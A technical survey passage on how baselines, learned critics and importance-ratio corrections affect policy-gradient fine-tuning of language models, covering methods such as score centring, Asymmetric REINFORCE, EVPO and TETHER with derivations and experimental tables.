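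Ren and colleagues also construct a case in which the critic's errors reverse the update. A response has four tokens, and only the first involves a choice. The two options are equally likely and lead to final rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start, but then predicts 0.35 after the better token and 0.65 after the worse one. With $\lambda = 0.8$, GAE gives the better token an advantage of $-0.048$ instead of the correct $+0.05$, which $\lambda = 1$ would give. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to the worse token appears to raise the expected reward by 0.0095 but actually lowers it by 0.01, exactly as the bound predicts.

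For real training runs, the bound is too loose to guarantee an improvement. With 20 turns and rewards between 0 and 1, the $\alpha^2$ term alone outweighs any possible gain once $\alpha$ exceeds about 2.6%, even if the advantages are exact. Small changes to each token's distribution also add up over a long output, so $\alpha$ can reach 22% over 1,000 tokens even if the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 per token. The bound also treats $\hat S$ as an exact expectation, without sampling noise. It is more useful for identifying which errors matter than for choosing a step size.

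The experiments in the paper complicate the case for removing action-dependent errors. One version of the method applies GAE across turns and gives every token in a turn the same advantage, so the critic's errors within a turn have no effect. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored slightly higher than one trained with PPO on three search benchmarks. Adding back differences between tokens, which do depend on the critic's predictions within a turn, helped much more:

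| Benchmark | PPO | Same advantage for the whole turn | With differences between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 40.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| GAIA | 31.7% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| HLE | 7.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% |

The critic's information about individual tokens apparently helped more than its errors hurt. But each setting had only one run, and PPO also used a different importance ratio. The rewards measured task success, not human preferences.

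### When baselines with equal variance lead to different policies

An error that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged at each step, but it can still affect where training ends, because each update changes which responses the policy samples next. In the two-response example, baselines of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from the optimal baseline, so the gradient has the same mean and variance with either. But an update with the 0.3 baseline makes whichever response was sampled more probable, while an update with 0.7 makes it less probable.

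*Beyond variance reduction* calls these behaviours committal and non-committal. It tests them on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that picks the worst action 88% of the time. The test uses the natural policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. Some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7 when the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, but all runs found the best action when it was 0.5 above, even though the variance is the same in both cases. Some runs also failed with the minimum-variance baseline itself, but none did with the value function as the baseline.

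The paper proves that in such a problem, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action with positive probability, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards always leads to the right one, despite its higher variance. In an experiment with two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a constant baseline of $-1$, the share of runs that got stuck on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% and then 22% as the step size increased.

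A similar pattern appeared in a simulated maze of four rooms, where the agent had to pass nearby goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. With a baseline that was 1 below the optimum, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines, it earned more and its policy stayed more varied, but it did not fully settle on the best route.

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, prove that the natural policy gradient can converge to a poor action without a baseline, but converges to the best action with probability one when the baseline is the exact value function. The expected shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The baseline helps by slowing how fast the policy concentrates on one action, not by reducing the variance of the updates, which has no upper limit with or without it.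 If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an action already has a probability of 99%, its advantage is at most 0.01, so sampling it again barely changes the policy. The probability of sampling any other action then falls no faster than $1/t$, slowly enough that the policy will eventually sample every action again. Without a baseline, that probability can fall exponentially, and the policy may never sample the best action.

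This guarantee can take many updates to have an effect. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an action with an expected reward of 0.95. It took about 8 million updates to shift to the best action, which had an expected reward of 0.97.

Mei and colleagues leave estimated baselines as an open question. Their argument suggests that if the baseline stayed 0.2 too low, an action with a probability of 99% would keep an estimated advantage of at least 0.19, however poor it was, and updates would keep raising its probability. By the same argument, a baseline that stayed 0.2 too high would keep moving the policy away from even the best action.

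These results come from small problems with natural gradients, and the theory of Mei and colleagues assumes one sampled action per update. The effect is probably weaker in language-model training, which averages over hundreds of responses and starts from a policy that is already good. Still, the earlier experiments on mathematics problems fit the same pattern, because a baseline of 0 narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, while a baseline near 1 largely preserved it.

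### What learned critics do in practice

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how much critics helped PPO and a related method, TRPO, on simulated robots. The critics fitted their training targets well, but those targets contained the critics' own earlier predictions. On a walking task, the predictions were off from the actual returns by about 50%. With the usual 2,000 actions per update, the gradient was only slightly less noisy with the learned critic than with no baseline. A value function fitted to 5 million samples reduced the noise much more.

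Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less. We would expect this if a baseline mainly prevents premature commitment, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanation. The gap could also arise because small improvements in each gradient add up over many updates, or because removing the baseline changes the size of the updates.

A more accurate critic can improve the policy update further. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) searched a population of randomly altered critics for one that fitted the returns better. This reduced the variance of the gradient estimates, brought them closer to the true gradient and led to higher returns on standard simulated control tasks.

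### Measuring which error dominates

Ilyas and colleagues estimated the true gradient from 10 million samples, then measured its cosine similarity with estimates from smaller batches. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At the usual batch size, the similarity was sometimes zero or negative.

Developers could use a similar test to find which error dominates in a human-feedback run. They would freeze the policy, score a very large set of its responses with the reward model, and compute a reference gradient with leave-one-out advantages. They would then use the usual training advantages to compute gradients on separate batches of increasing size, and compare each gradient with the reference. If the similarity is low for small batches but approaches 1 for large ones, noise is the main problem. If it levels off well below 1, the advantages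 contain an action-dependent error, and raising $\lambda$ or retraining the critic should help.

Noise has other causes besides a poor baseline. To isolate the baseline's effect, developers could repeat the test at the normal batch size, using the mean reward of many extra responses to each prompt as a nearly exact baseline. If the similarity hardly improves, a more accurate baseline would help little, and a larger batch would help more. The critic's explained variance can't replace these tests, because it falls both when the critic gets the overall level of its values wrong for each prompt and when it ranks tokens wrongly.

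Both gradients in this test use the same reward model, so comparing them can't reveal the reward model's errors. To find those, developers need new human judgements. Annotators would compare pairs of the current policy's responses to the same prompt, and developers would check whether the preferred response had the higher advantage. Random disagreements matter less, but if annotators often prefer the shorter response when the longer one has the higher advantage, the error is action-dependent, and training will make responses longer.

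## Baselines when the responses come from another policy

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged assumes that the current policy generated the responses, which is rarely quite true in practice. Developers often take several gradient steps on each batch, so from the second step on, the data come from an older policy. Sampling also runs ahead of training, because waiting for the slowest response would leave hardware idle. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that coding tasks may take anywhere from minutes to days, so several versions of the policy can generate parts of a single response. Human feedback can add to the delay, since people may need minutes or hours to judge a response.

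The policy that generates responses can differ from the policy being trained even when their parameters are identical. Most systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In one 4-bit number format, $(0.5+0.5)+2$ equals 3, but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ equals 2. Developers widen the difference between the policies when they run the sampling program at lower precision to save time.

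### Why the baseline stops being neutral

Call the policy that wrote the responses the sampler, $\mu$. The importance ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\mu$ corrects for the difference exactly, and with it any baseline $b$ still drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\rho\, b\, s] = b\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0.$$

But the ratio of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If every token had a ratio of 1.01, a 1,000-token response would have a ratio of about 21,000, and a few such responses would dominate the batch. Developers therefore truncate large ratios, mask responses with extreme ratios, clip all ratios into a narrow range, or drop the ratios altogether. Each method replaces $\rho$ with another weight $f(\rho)$, so the sum is no longer the gradient of a constant and usually isn't zero.

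Suppose the sampler gives a good and a bad response with equal probability, while the current policy gives the good one 80% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. If both responses earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the expected update should be zero. With the log-odds of the good response as the only parameter, it is:

| Weight on each response | Expected update from a constant reward of 1 |
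|---|---|
| Full ratio | 0 |
| Ratio truncated at 1 | $-0.06$ |
| Ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2 | $-0.20$ |
| Ratio masked outside 0.5 to 2 | $+0.16$ |
| No ratio | $-0.30$ |

Subtracting a baseline of 1 from every reward changes the expected update by the negative of what a constant reward of 1 would add. Without an importance ratio, that constant reward adds $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which makes the policy imitate the sampler. A negative baseline therefore pulls the policy towards the sampler and a positive one pushes it away, as Le Roux and colleagues prove.

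This makes a reward model's arbitrary zero point more harmful. If the scores for a prompt are all high and the baseline is the batch mean, subtracting the baseline leaves a positive constant in that prompt's advantages. In on-policy training, this constant only adds noise. With altered importance ratios, it also changes the expected update. Without ratios, the update pushes the policy toward all the sampler's responses to that prompt, good and bad, and away from all the sampler's responses to a prompt whose scores happen to be low.

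### The gradient as a covariance

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, propose changing the quantity that training estimates. In on-policy training the score function averages zero, so the policy gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the score function. With altered ratios, let $\tilde s = f(\rho)\,s$ be the weighted score. The usual estimate then splits into two parts:

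$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,\tilde s] = \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R, \tilde s) + \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\tilde s].$$

Only the last term changes when a constant is added to every reward. Han and Hu drop this term and estimate the covariance, which equals the true gradient if the ratios are complete or the two policies agree. Otherwise the covariance is an approximation, because it measures how rewards and scores vary together among the sampler's responses.

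Estimating a covariance requires subtracting the mean from only one of the two variables. The group-mean baseline subtracts the average reward of the sampled responses from each reward. Score centring instead subtracts the exact expected value of the weighted score from each weighted score.

When each response has a single ratio, the group mean is sufficient. Deviations from it add up to zero, so subtracting any fixed vector $m$ from every weighted score changes nothing:

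$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(\tilde s_i - m) = \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,\tilde s_i.$$

This is fortunate, since the exact mean score of whole responses would require a sum over all possible texts.

Many systems use a separate ratio for each token, which keeps the numbers manageable. Even unaltered, these ratios do not give the exact gradient, because they correct the choice of each token but not the distribution of the text before it. If the system alters the ratios, the mean weighted score depends on the text so far, which differs between responses, so the group mean can no longer cancel it. This leaves a bias equal to the covariance between the reward and the sum of these mean scores over the response. Score centring removes the bias by subtracting the mean at every position. This is feasible with per-token ratios because each mean is a sum over possible next tokens.

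Score centring also lets any constant baseline give an unbiased estimate of this covariance, even with one response per prompt. But the estimate can have much higher variance than with the group mean if the constant is far from the best one for that prompt.

### Drift towards the sampler

Marek and Ryabinin, who introduced score centring, call the unwanted term drift. Drift pulls the policy towards the sampler's next-token probabilities after text that is likely to lead to a correct answer, where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes the policy away from them after text with a mistake in it. Both effects occur whether or not the next token matters. Imitating a fixed model would be harmless, but the sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the policy. Each time the system copies the new parameters to the sampler, it adds the distortion again, so the error can build up over many steps.

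An exact value function for the sampler at every token would also cancel drift, so a good critic can help here in a way that a group mean cannot. Score centring needs no critic, but it uses the sampler's probabilities at each position. Storing all of them for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes, but keeping only those of the 128 most probable tokens at each position worked equally well.

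The experiments tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using mathematics problems and a checker, with progressively less precise samplers. With 8-bit arithmetic, training was stable without any correction. When the sampler also stored its results for earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached a training accuracy of 52% and truncated ratios 51%. In the harshest setting, score centring reached 30%, truncated ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%. The distortions were deliberately severe, to show within hundreds of steps what milder ones might do over a long run, a plausible but untested extrapolation.

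However, when a smaller model's sampler was updated only every 64 steps, score centring worked best when combined with truncated or masked ratios. This makes sense because centring does not correct the covariance for the difference between the two policies, and that difference grows as the sampler becomes stale.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, drop the ratios and use the baseline's influence deliberately. Their update follows

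$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

A low baseline $V$ emphasises successes, and a high one emphasises failures. The argument for a low baseline is that a policy can learn little from another policy's failures if it would rarely make the same mistakes.

For a policy that stores a separate number for each response, they work out where training ends. If $V$ is below the sampler's mean reward $V^\mu$, the final policy is

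$$\pi(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-\tau,\; 0\big)}{V^\mu - V},$$

where $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If $V$ equals the mean, only the response with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$ survives (or several, if they tie). That response need not be the best one, since a common, fairly good response can beat a rare, excellent one.

If the sampler gives three responses with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, its mean reward is 0.34.

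| Baseline | Reward 0 | Reward 0.6 | Reward 1 | Mean reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 37% | 48% | 15% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0% | 71% | 29% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 79% | 21% | 0.69 |
| 0.34 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

A very low baseline is safe but slow. With a baseline of 0 or 0.2, the policy eventually reaches the best response if each round samples from the policy trained in the previous one. With a baseline of 0.34, training eliminates the best response, and further rounds can't bring it back. In this example, the same happens with any baseline above about 0.29, so a baseline just below the mean isn't always low enough to preserve the best response.

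This reverses the on-policy pattern, where low baselines made policies converge too early. With a fixed sampler, the policy's updates don't affect which responses it learns from next, and a low baseline keeps moving the policy back towards the sampler's full range of responses.

Arnal and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the models on competition problems, using a checker that gave rewards of $1$ or $-1$, and updated the sampler every 250 steps. The baseline was the mean reward of eight responses plus a fixed shift. With negative shifts, training was stable, and accuracy tended to improve as the shift approached zero. With shifts of zero or above, accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed, and it collapsed sooner for larger shifts. All seven Llama runs with a shift of zero collapsed, though only near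 the end of training. They suggest a shift of about $-0.1$.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO using stale responses. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4%. But GRPO scored higher on all three sets of contest problems from AMC and AIME, so the lower baseline did not help on every benchmark.

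### Two ways to keep the best policy fixed

Once training reaches the best policy, further updates should keep it there. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) call an update with this property consistent and ask which updates are. They consider updates that multiply each response's score function by a weight and an advantage whose baseline depends only on the prompt.

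Without a KL penalty, the weights at the best policy must be proportional to the importance ratios of whole responses. The best policy never writes bad responses, but an old sampler may keep supplying them. Their advantages never reach zero, so they keep affecting the policy unless their ratios are zero. Importance ratios of whole responses have enormous variance, which is why developers altered them.

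A KL penalty allows a second route, which needs no ratios but does need the right baseline. The soft value of a policy is its expected reward after the penalty:

$$V_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The regression methods estimate $V^*$, the optimal soft value. Under the best policy, the penalised reward equals $V^*$ for every response. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, so that the best policy solves it 40.5% of the time. A correct answer then has a penalised reward of $1-\log(0.405/0.2) = 0.295$, and a wrong one has $0-\log(0.595/0.8) = 0.295$.

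The group mean of these penalised rewards is therefore also 0.295, whichever policy wrote the responses, and every advantage is zero. Away from the best policy, the group mean generally differs from $V^*$, but consistency doesn't require them to match there. The plain mean reward is not a consistent baseline. If the sampler solves the problem 20% of the time, the plain mean is 0.2, so even at the best policy every response has an advantage of 0.095, and training moves the policy back towards the sampler.

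With this baseline, the update is gradient descent on the variance of the penalised rewards within a group, which amounts to REBEL's loss extended to larger groups. The argument assumes that the text changes only by adding each chosen token, so it fails when a tool or a user adds random replies.

### A lower baseline as caution

Even if the best policy is a fixed point, training may not find it from limited data. Cao and colleagues prove that with $n$ prompts, the policy that minimises this variance is worse than the best one by at most order $\sqrt{(1+C)/n}$, where $C$ measures the worst mismatch between the sampler's responses and those of any policy that training could produce. The data must therefore cover every candidate policy. This is a strong requirement, and APA's failure on a fixed dataset shows the risk of not meeting it.

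Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ relaxes this requirement and adds $\delta$ times the gradient of ordinary imitation of the sampler's responses. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the result is the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. This is called pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, and it keeps the policy from benefiting from overestimated rewards for responses that the data barely cover. The guarantee then needs only single-policy coverage, so the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

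*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) had already described the shift as plain REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy. The pessimism argument uses the same algebra and adds a reason why imitation should help. But it does not directly explain the collapses that Arnal and colleagues saw, because it assumes a KL penalty that their training objective lacked. The shift in the theorem is also much smaller than the one they recommend. With $m$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, it is $\delta = (m-1)/(2m\sqrt n)$, or about 0.004 for eight responses to 10,000 prompts. The recommended shift is 0.1 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, which corresponds to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

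### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues instead shrink the weight of each failure as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. Their update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathbf 1\{R\ge 0\}\,R\,s\big] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathbf 1\{R<0\}\,\min(\rho,1)\,R\,s\big].$$

Correct responses always count fully, so the policy can quickly learn a good answer that it rarely gives.

In this method the baseline mainly sets the balance between successes and failures. With rewards of $1$ and $-1$, a share $p$ of correct responses and a baseline $c$, successes make up an effective share of the training data equal to

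$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)c}.$$

A baseline equal to the mean reward, $2p-1$, always gives an effective share of one half. To find the best share, Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school problems, using one dataset with 10% correct responses and another with 50%. With both datasets, accuracy was highest when the effective share was 10% to 20%. For the 50% dataset, that range corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the mean reward of zero.

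That seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, whose shift of $-0.1$ raises the effective share of correct responses from 50% to 55% on a problem that the sampler solves half the time. The different weights can explain this, because emphasising failures is safer when the weights on failures taper off.

The rule that a baseline below the mean reward is safe applies to each prompt separately, as a plain REINFORCE run in the same paper also shows. Training collapsed with a baseline of zero, even though about a third of the responses were wrong, which put the average reward across all prompts at roughly 0.33. On any problem that the sampler solved less than half the time, the baseline was above the mean reward.

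### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The collapses have at least three possible causes: failed responses that keep affecting the policy's updates after it has stopped producing them, drift towards a distorted sampler, and poor coverage. A lower baseline should help with the first and third, so we cannot use its success in the runs by Arnal and colleagues to distinguish between them.

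Marek and Ryabinin's test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model suggests that there is more than one cause. They gave the sampler slightly altered parameters and trained the model on arithmetic puzzles. When they never updated the sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, which contain no negative examples. When they updated it after every step, training was least stable with those rewards and most stable with group-centred rewards.

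A direct test of drift would compare baseline shifts of $-0.1$, 0 and $0.1$ with two samplers, one old but numerically exact and the other fresh but imprecise. Moving the average advantage away from zero in either direction should increase drift. If drift is the main problem with the imprecise sampler, the negative shift that helps with an old sampler should hurt with the imprecise one.

Developers could also repeat the collapsing runs with a shift of zero and add score centring. If drift caused the collapse, centring should prevent it. If old failures caused it, centring should not be enough, because it does not remove the covariance between rewards and scores. In that case, tapering the weights of the failures should prevent the collapse.

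If coverage explains the shift, more data should reduce the shift needed. In the theory of Cao and colleagues, the shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so 100 times as many prompts should reduce it to a tenth. The other two explanations give no reason to expect this.

All the training results in this section come from tasks with a checker. A test with a reward model trained on human preferences would have to express the shift relative to the spread of scores within each group, because the model's scores have no natural units and a shift of 0.1 would have no fixed meaning.

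## Whether a learned value function is worth its cost

A critic is a second network to store, train and run, and a bad one makes training worse. Using the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline removes the need for a critic, but every token in a response then gets the same advantage, and no group of responses can be used for training until the slowest one is finished. If one response in twenty takes unusually long, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one slow response. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), from Mistral AI, adds that when generation and training run at the same time, this waiting makes the data more off-policy.

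Between April and November 2026, five research teams proposed ways to make critics more useful. All five used rewards from automatic checks of success, so their results apply only indirectly to learning from human preferences.

### What a critic costs

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) estimates the compute required by counting arithmetic operations. Generating or scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. With GRPO, the policy generates each token, recomputes its probability and trains on it, for a total of about ten operations per parameter. A critic of the same size scores each token and trains on it, which adds about eight. The table gives the paper's totals for a 200-step run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, including any pretraining of the critic.

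| Method | Source of the value estimates | Computation relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Mean reward of the group | 1 |
| PPO | Critic | 1.8 |
| VC-PPO | Pretrained critic | 2.1 |
| GenAC | Critic that reasons in text before it predicts | 4.5 |
| VinePPO | Extra continuations of partial responses | 7.8 |

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) replaces the critic with continuations sampled from the policy at intermediate points in each response. The mean reward of the continuations from a point is an unbiased estimate of the value there. The table assumes four continuations about every 120 tokens, which is why VinePPO needs so much compute.

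The difference in running time can be smaller. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that each gradient step took 27% to 40% longer with a critic than with a modern variant of GRPO. The difference is probably this small because generating text takes up much of the time with either method. Venkatraman and colleagues' critics needed 16 extra GPUs, which increased the hardware for each run by 50% to 100%.

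### How accurate ordinary critics are

Shan and colleagues trained critics to predict how often a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, would finish a partial solution correctly. They tried critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and repeated each training run ten times. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the error varied widely between runs with critics of the same size.

Another test is closer to what token-level advantages require. The researchers generated several next passages for the same partial solution, estimated each one's true value from 32 continuations, and checked whether the critic scored the best passage highest.

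| Possible passages | Chance | Ordinary critic | GenAC's critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

An ordinary critic therefore provides some information about individual steps, but not much. Shan and colleagues attribute this partly to the critic computing each prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some value functions require more sequential steps than one such pass allows. Their critic, GenAC, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its input includes the policy's size and recent average reward. The complexity result concerns specially constructed problems, so the experiment is better evidence. In it, GenAC became more accurate with size and varied less between runs.

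The critic also needed training on the policy's actual results. GPT-5, which had no such training, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Predicting whether a particular policy will finish a solution requires knowledge of both that policy and mathematics.

The more accurate critic improved the policy only slightly. On six mathematics benchmarks, GenAC averaged 51.9% in a single run. VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary pretrained critic, averaged 50.9% over three runs, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. GenAC's lead over VC-PPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four benchmarks, the two were within about half a point of each other. All methods trained for the same number of steps, so GRPO used less computation than GenAC.

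### Explained variance as a switch

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, propose using the critic only when it reduces noise. They test this with the explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions $\hat V$ account for:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

A reward is the true value plus luck in the rest of the response. Let $v$ be the variance of the true values, $n$ the variance due to luck, and $e$ the variance of the critic's errors. Subtracting the mean reward leaves advantages with a variance of $v+n$, and subtracting the critic's predictions leaves $e+n$. Putting these into the formula gives

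$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{v-e}{v+n}.$$

The explained variance is therefore positive exactly when the critic leaves less variance than the mean reward does. Its size is harder to interpret. If the policy solves half of the prompts 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, then $v = 0.04$ and $n = 0.21$, so even a critic that predicts each prompt's success rate exactly would have an explained variance of only 0.16.

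EVPO calculates the critic's explained variance for each group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the critic's predictions from the rewards if this value is positive, and the group mean otherwise. A positive value within a group suggests that the critic's predictions distinguish promising partial responses from poor ones. A positive value over a batch of different prompts might only mean that the predictions distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, which group means also do.

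Pan and colleagues prove that this rule never leaves more variance in the advantages than the better of the two baselines. The proof assumes the exact explained variance is known, but a small group gives only a rough estimate of it. The rule also uses the rewards of the same responses to choose their baseline, which slightly biases the gradient.

In one experiment, researchers added random noise to the predictions of a well-trained critic. The policy did worse as the noise increased, and failed completely when the noise was about 20 times the typical prediction. The noise did not depend on the policy's choice of token, so it left the expected gradient unchanged before clipping and normalisation. Higher variance alone can therefore make training fail.

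They then compared EVPO with PPO and GRPO on two grid puzzles (Sokoban and FrozenLake), an online shopping task called WebShop, and competition mathematics. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the first three tasks, which take several turns, and a 7-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems, which take one turn. The table gives each method's highest success rate during training, measured on 32 validation problems per task.

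| Task | Before training | GRPO | PPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 13.9% | 15.6% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 13.3% | 23.4% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 2.5% | 14.3% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 33.2% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.6% |

PPO did much better than GRPO on multi-turn tasks, but no better on mathematics. The comparison favours PPO and EVPO, because the researchers chose the learning rates based on PPO's results and reused them for GRPO. EVPO's lead on mathematics is also small for a test with 32 problems. Switching between the critic and the group mean doesn't save memory, since EVPO has to keep and train the critic even when it uses the group mean.

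### Information that the policy does not have

Venkatraman and colleagues try to make the critic more accurate by giving it information that the policy does not receive, such as the correct answer. Let $h$ be the text before the next token $y_t$, and let $z$ be the extra information. If $z$ is independent of $y_t$ given $h$, the usual proof still shows that the baseline $b(h,z)$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

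The critic can therefore receive a reference answer, or the other responses in the group and their rewards. It must not receive the rest of the response it is evaluating, that response's reward, or any later feedback on it. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave a critic the complete response and its reward, and it learned to output the reward. Its training error fell to zero, but every advantage computed from it would also be zero.

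The privileged information in these experiments helps because it makes the value easier for a network to compute. A critic without the solved grid has to work out much of the Sudoku puzzle before it can judge a move. The exact value function is the same with or without this information, because a puzzle already determines its solution and a fixed policy samples its responses independently.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task. The first, Reasoning Gym, is a collection of automatically generated puzzles. In the second, CodeIO, the policy predicts a program's output or finds an input that produces a given output. In the third, Sudoku, it fills in one cell per turn. All critics used $\lambda = 1$ and were pretrained for only 20 updates.

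| Task | Responses per prompt | Privileged information | Order by final training reward, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Correct answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Correct answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group mean |
| CodeIO | 4 | Three other responses and their rewards | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic |
| Sudoku | 4 | Solved grid | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic |

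The privileged critic came first every time, and its improvement over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku. The CodeIO result is the most relevant to human preferences, because open-ended requests rarely have a single correct answer, but a system can always generate other responses. The averages come from only two or three runs and measure reward on training tasks, not performance on new ones. The runs with a critic also used more GPUs than those without, so the comparison between the two critics, which used the same hardware, is fairer.

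Manvi and colleagues gave their critic many more examples. For each of 32 responses to a mathematics problem, the critic received the other responses and their rewards. To check its predictions, the researchers had the policy generate eight continuations from each of nine points in each of 16 responses.

| Mean squared error | First third of the response | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
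| Critic without other responses | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Critic with other responses | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The errors fell by more than half, but the ordinary critic was a weak comparison. In the middle third, its error was above 0.25, the most that always predicting a 50% chance of success could produce. In a separate comparison, the other responses improved predictions more than the correct answer did. This makes sense because the correct answer contains no information about how often the policy reaches it.

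### TETHER's mix of critic and group mean

Instead of switching between two baselines, Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, mixes them. With $B$ for the leave-one-out mean and $w$ for the critic's weight, the baseline is

$$b = (1-w)\,B + w\,\hat V.$$

After each batch, the system finds the weight that would have predicted the rewards with the smallest squared error:

$$w^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R-B)(\hat V-B)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V-B)^2\big]},$$

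limited to the range from 0 to 1. It averages this with earlier weights and uses the result only for the next batch, so no reward affects its own baseline. Pan and colleagues had rejected a continuous mix because the best weight depends on the unknown true values. Fitting the weight to observed rewards avoids this problem, since the luck in the rewards averages out.

When a prompt has a 50% success rate, the mean of three other rewards has a squared error of 0.083 at the start of a response. If the critic's squared error is 0.04 and the two errors are independent, the best mixture puts a weight of 0.68 on the critic and has a squared error of 0.027. EVPO's switch could at best choose the critic alone, with a squared error of 0.04.

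TETHER started with no weight on the critic. It reached higher training rewards than an ordinary critic in all four tests. Compared with the group mean, it did better on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs in Lean, about the same on CodeIO, and worse on Sudoku. Nobody has combined TETHER with the solved grid that helped so much on Sudoku.

### Pretraining critics at 35 and 397 billion parameters

Shen and colleagues trained critics for much larger models, Intern-S2-Preview-35B and Intern-S2-397B, with responses of up to 50,000 and 62,000 tokens. They found two problems with the usual pretraining.

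The initial policy rarely produces long, correct answers. Only 5% of its responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% after 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning. A critic trained only on the initial policy's responses could learn that long responses fail, and then give misleading estimates once the policy has learned to reason for longer. The researchers therefore pretrained the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. This raised the 35-billion-parameter policy's final average from 79.9% to 80.8%. But the broader dataset also had almost ten times as many tokens, and it came from earlier training runs that a developer starting from scratch would not have.

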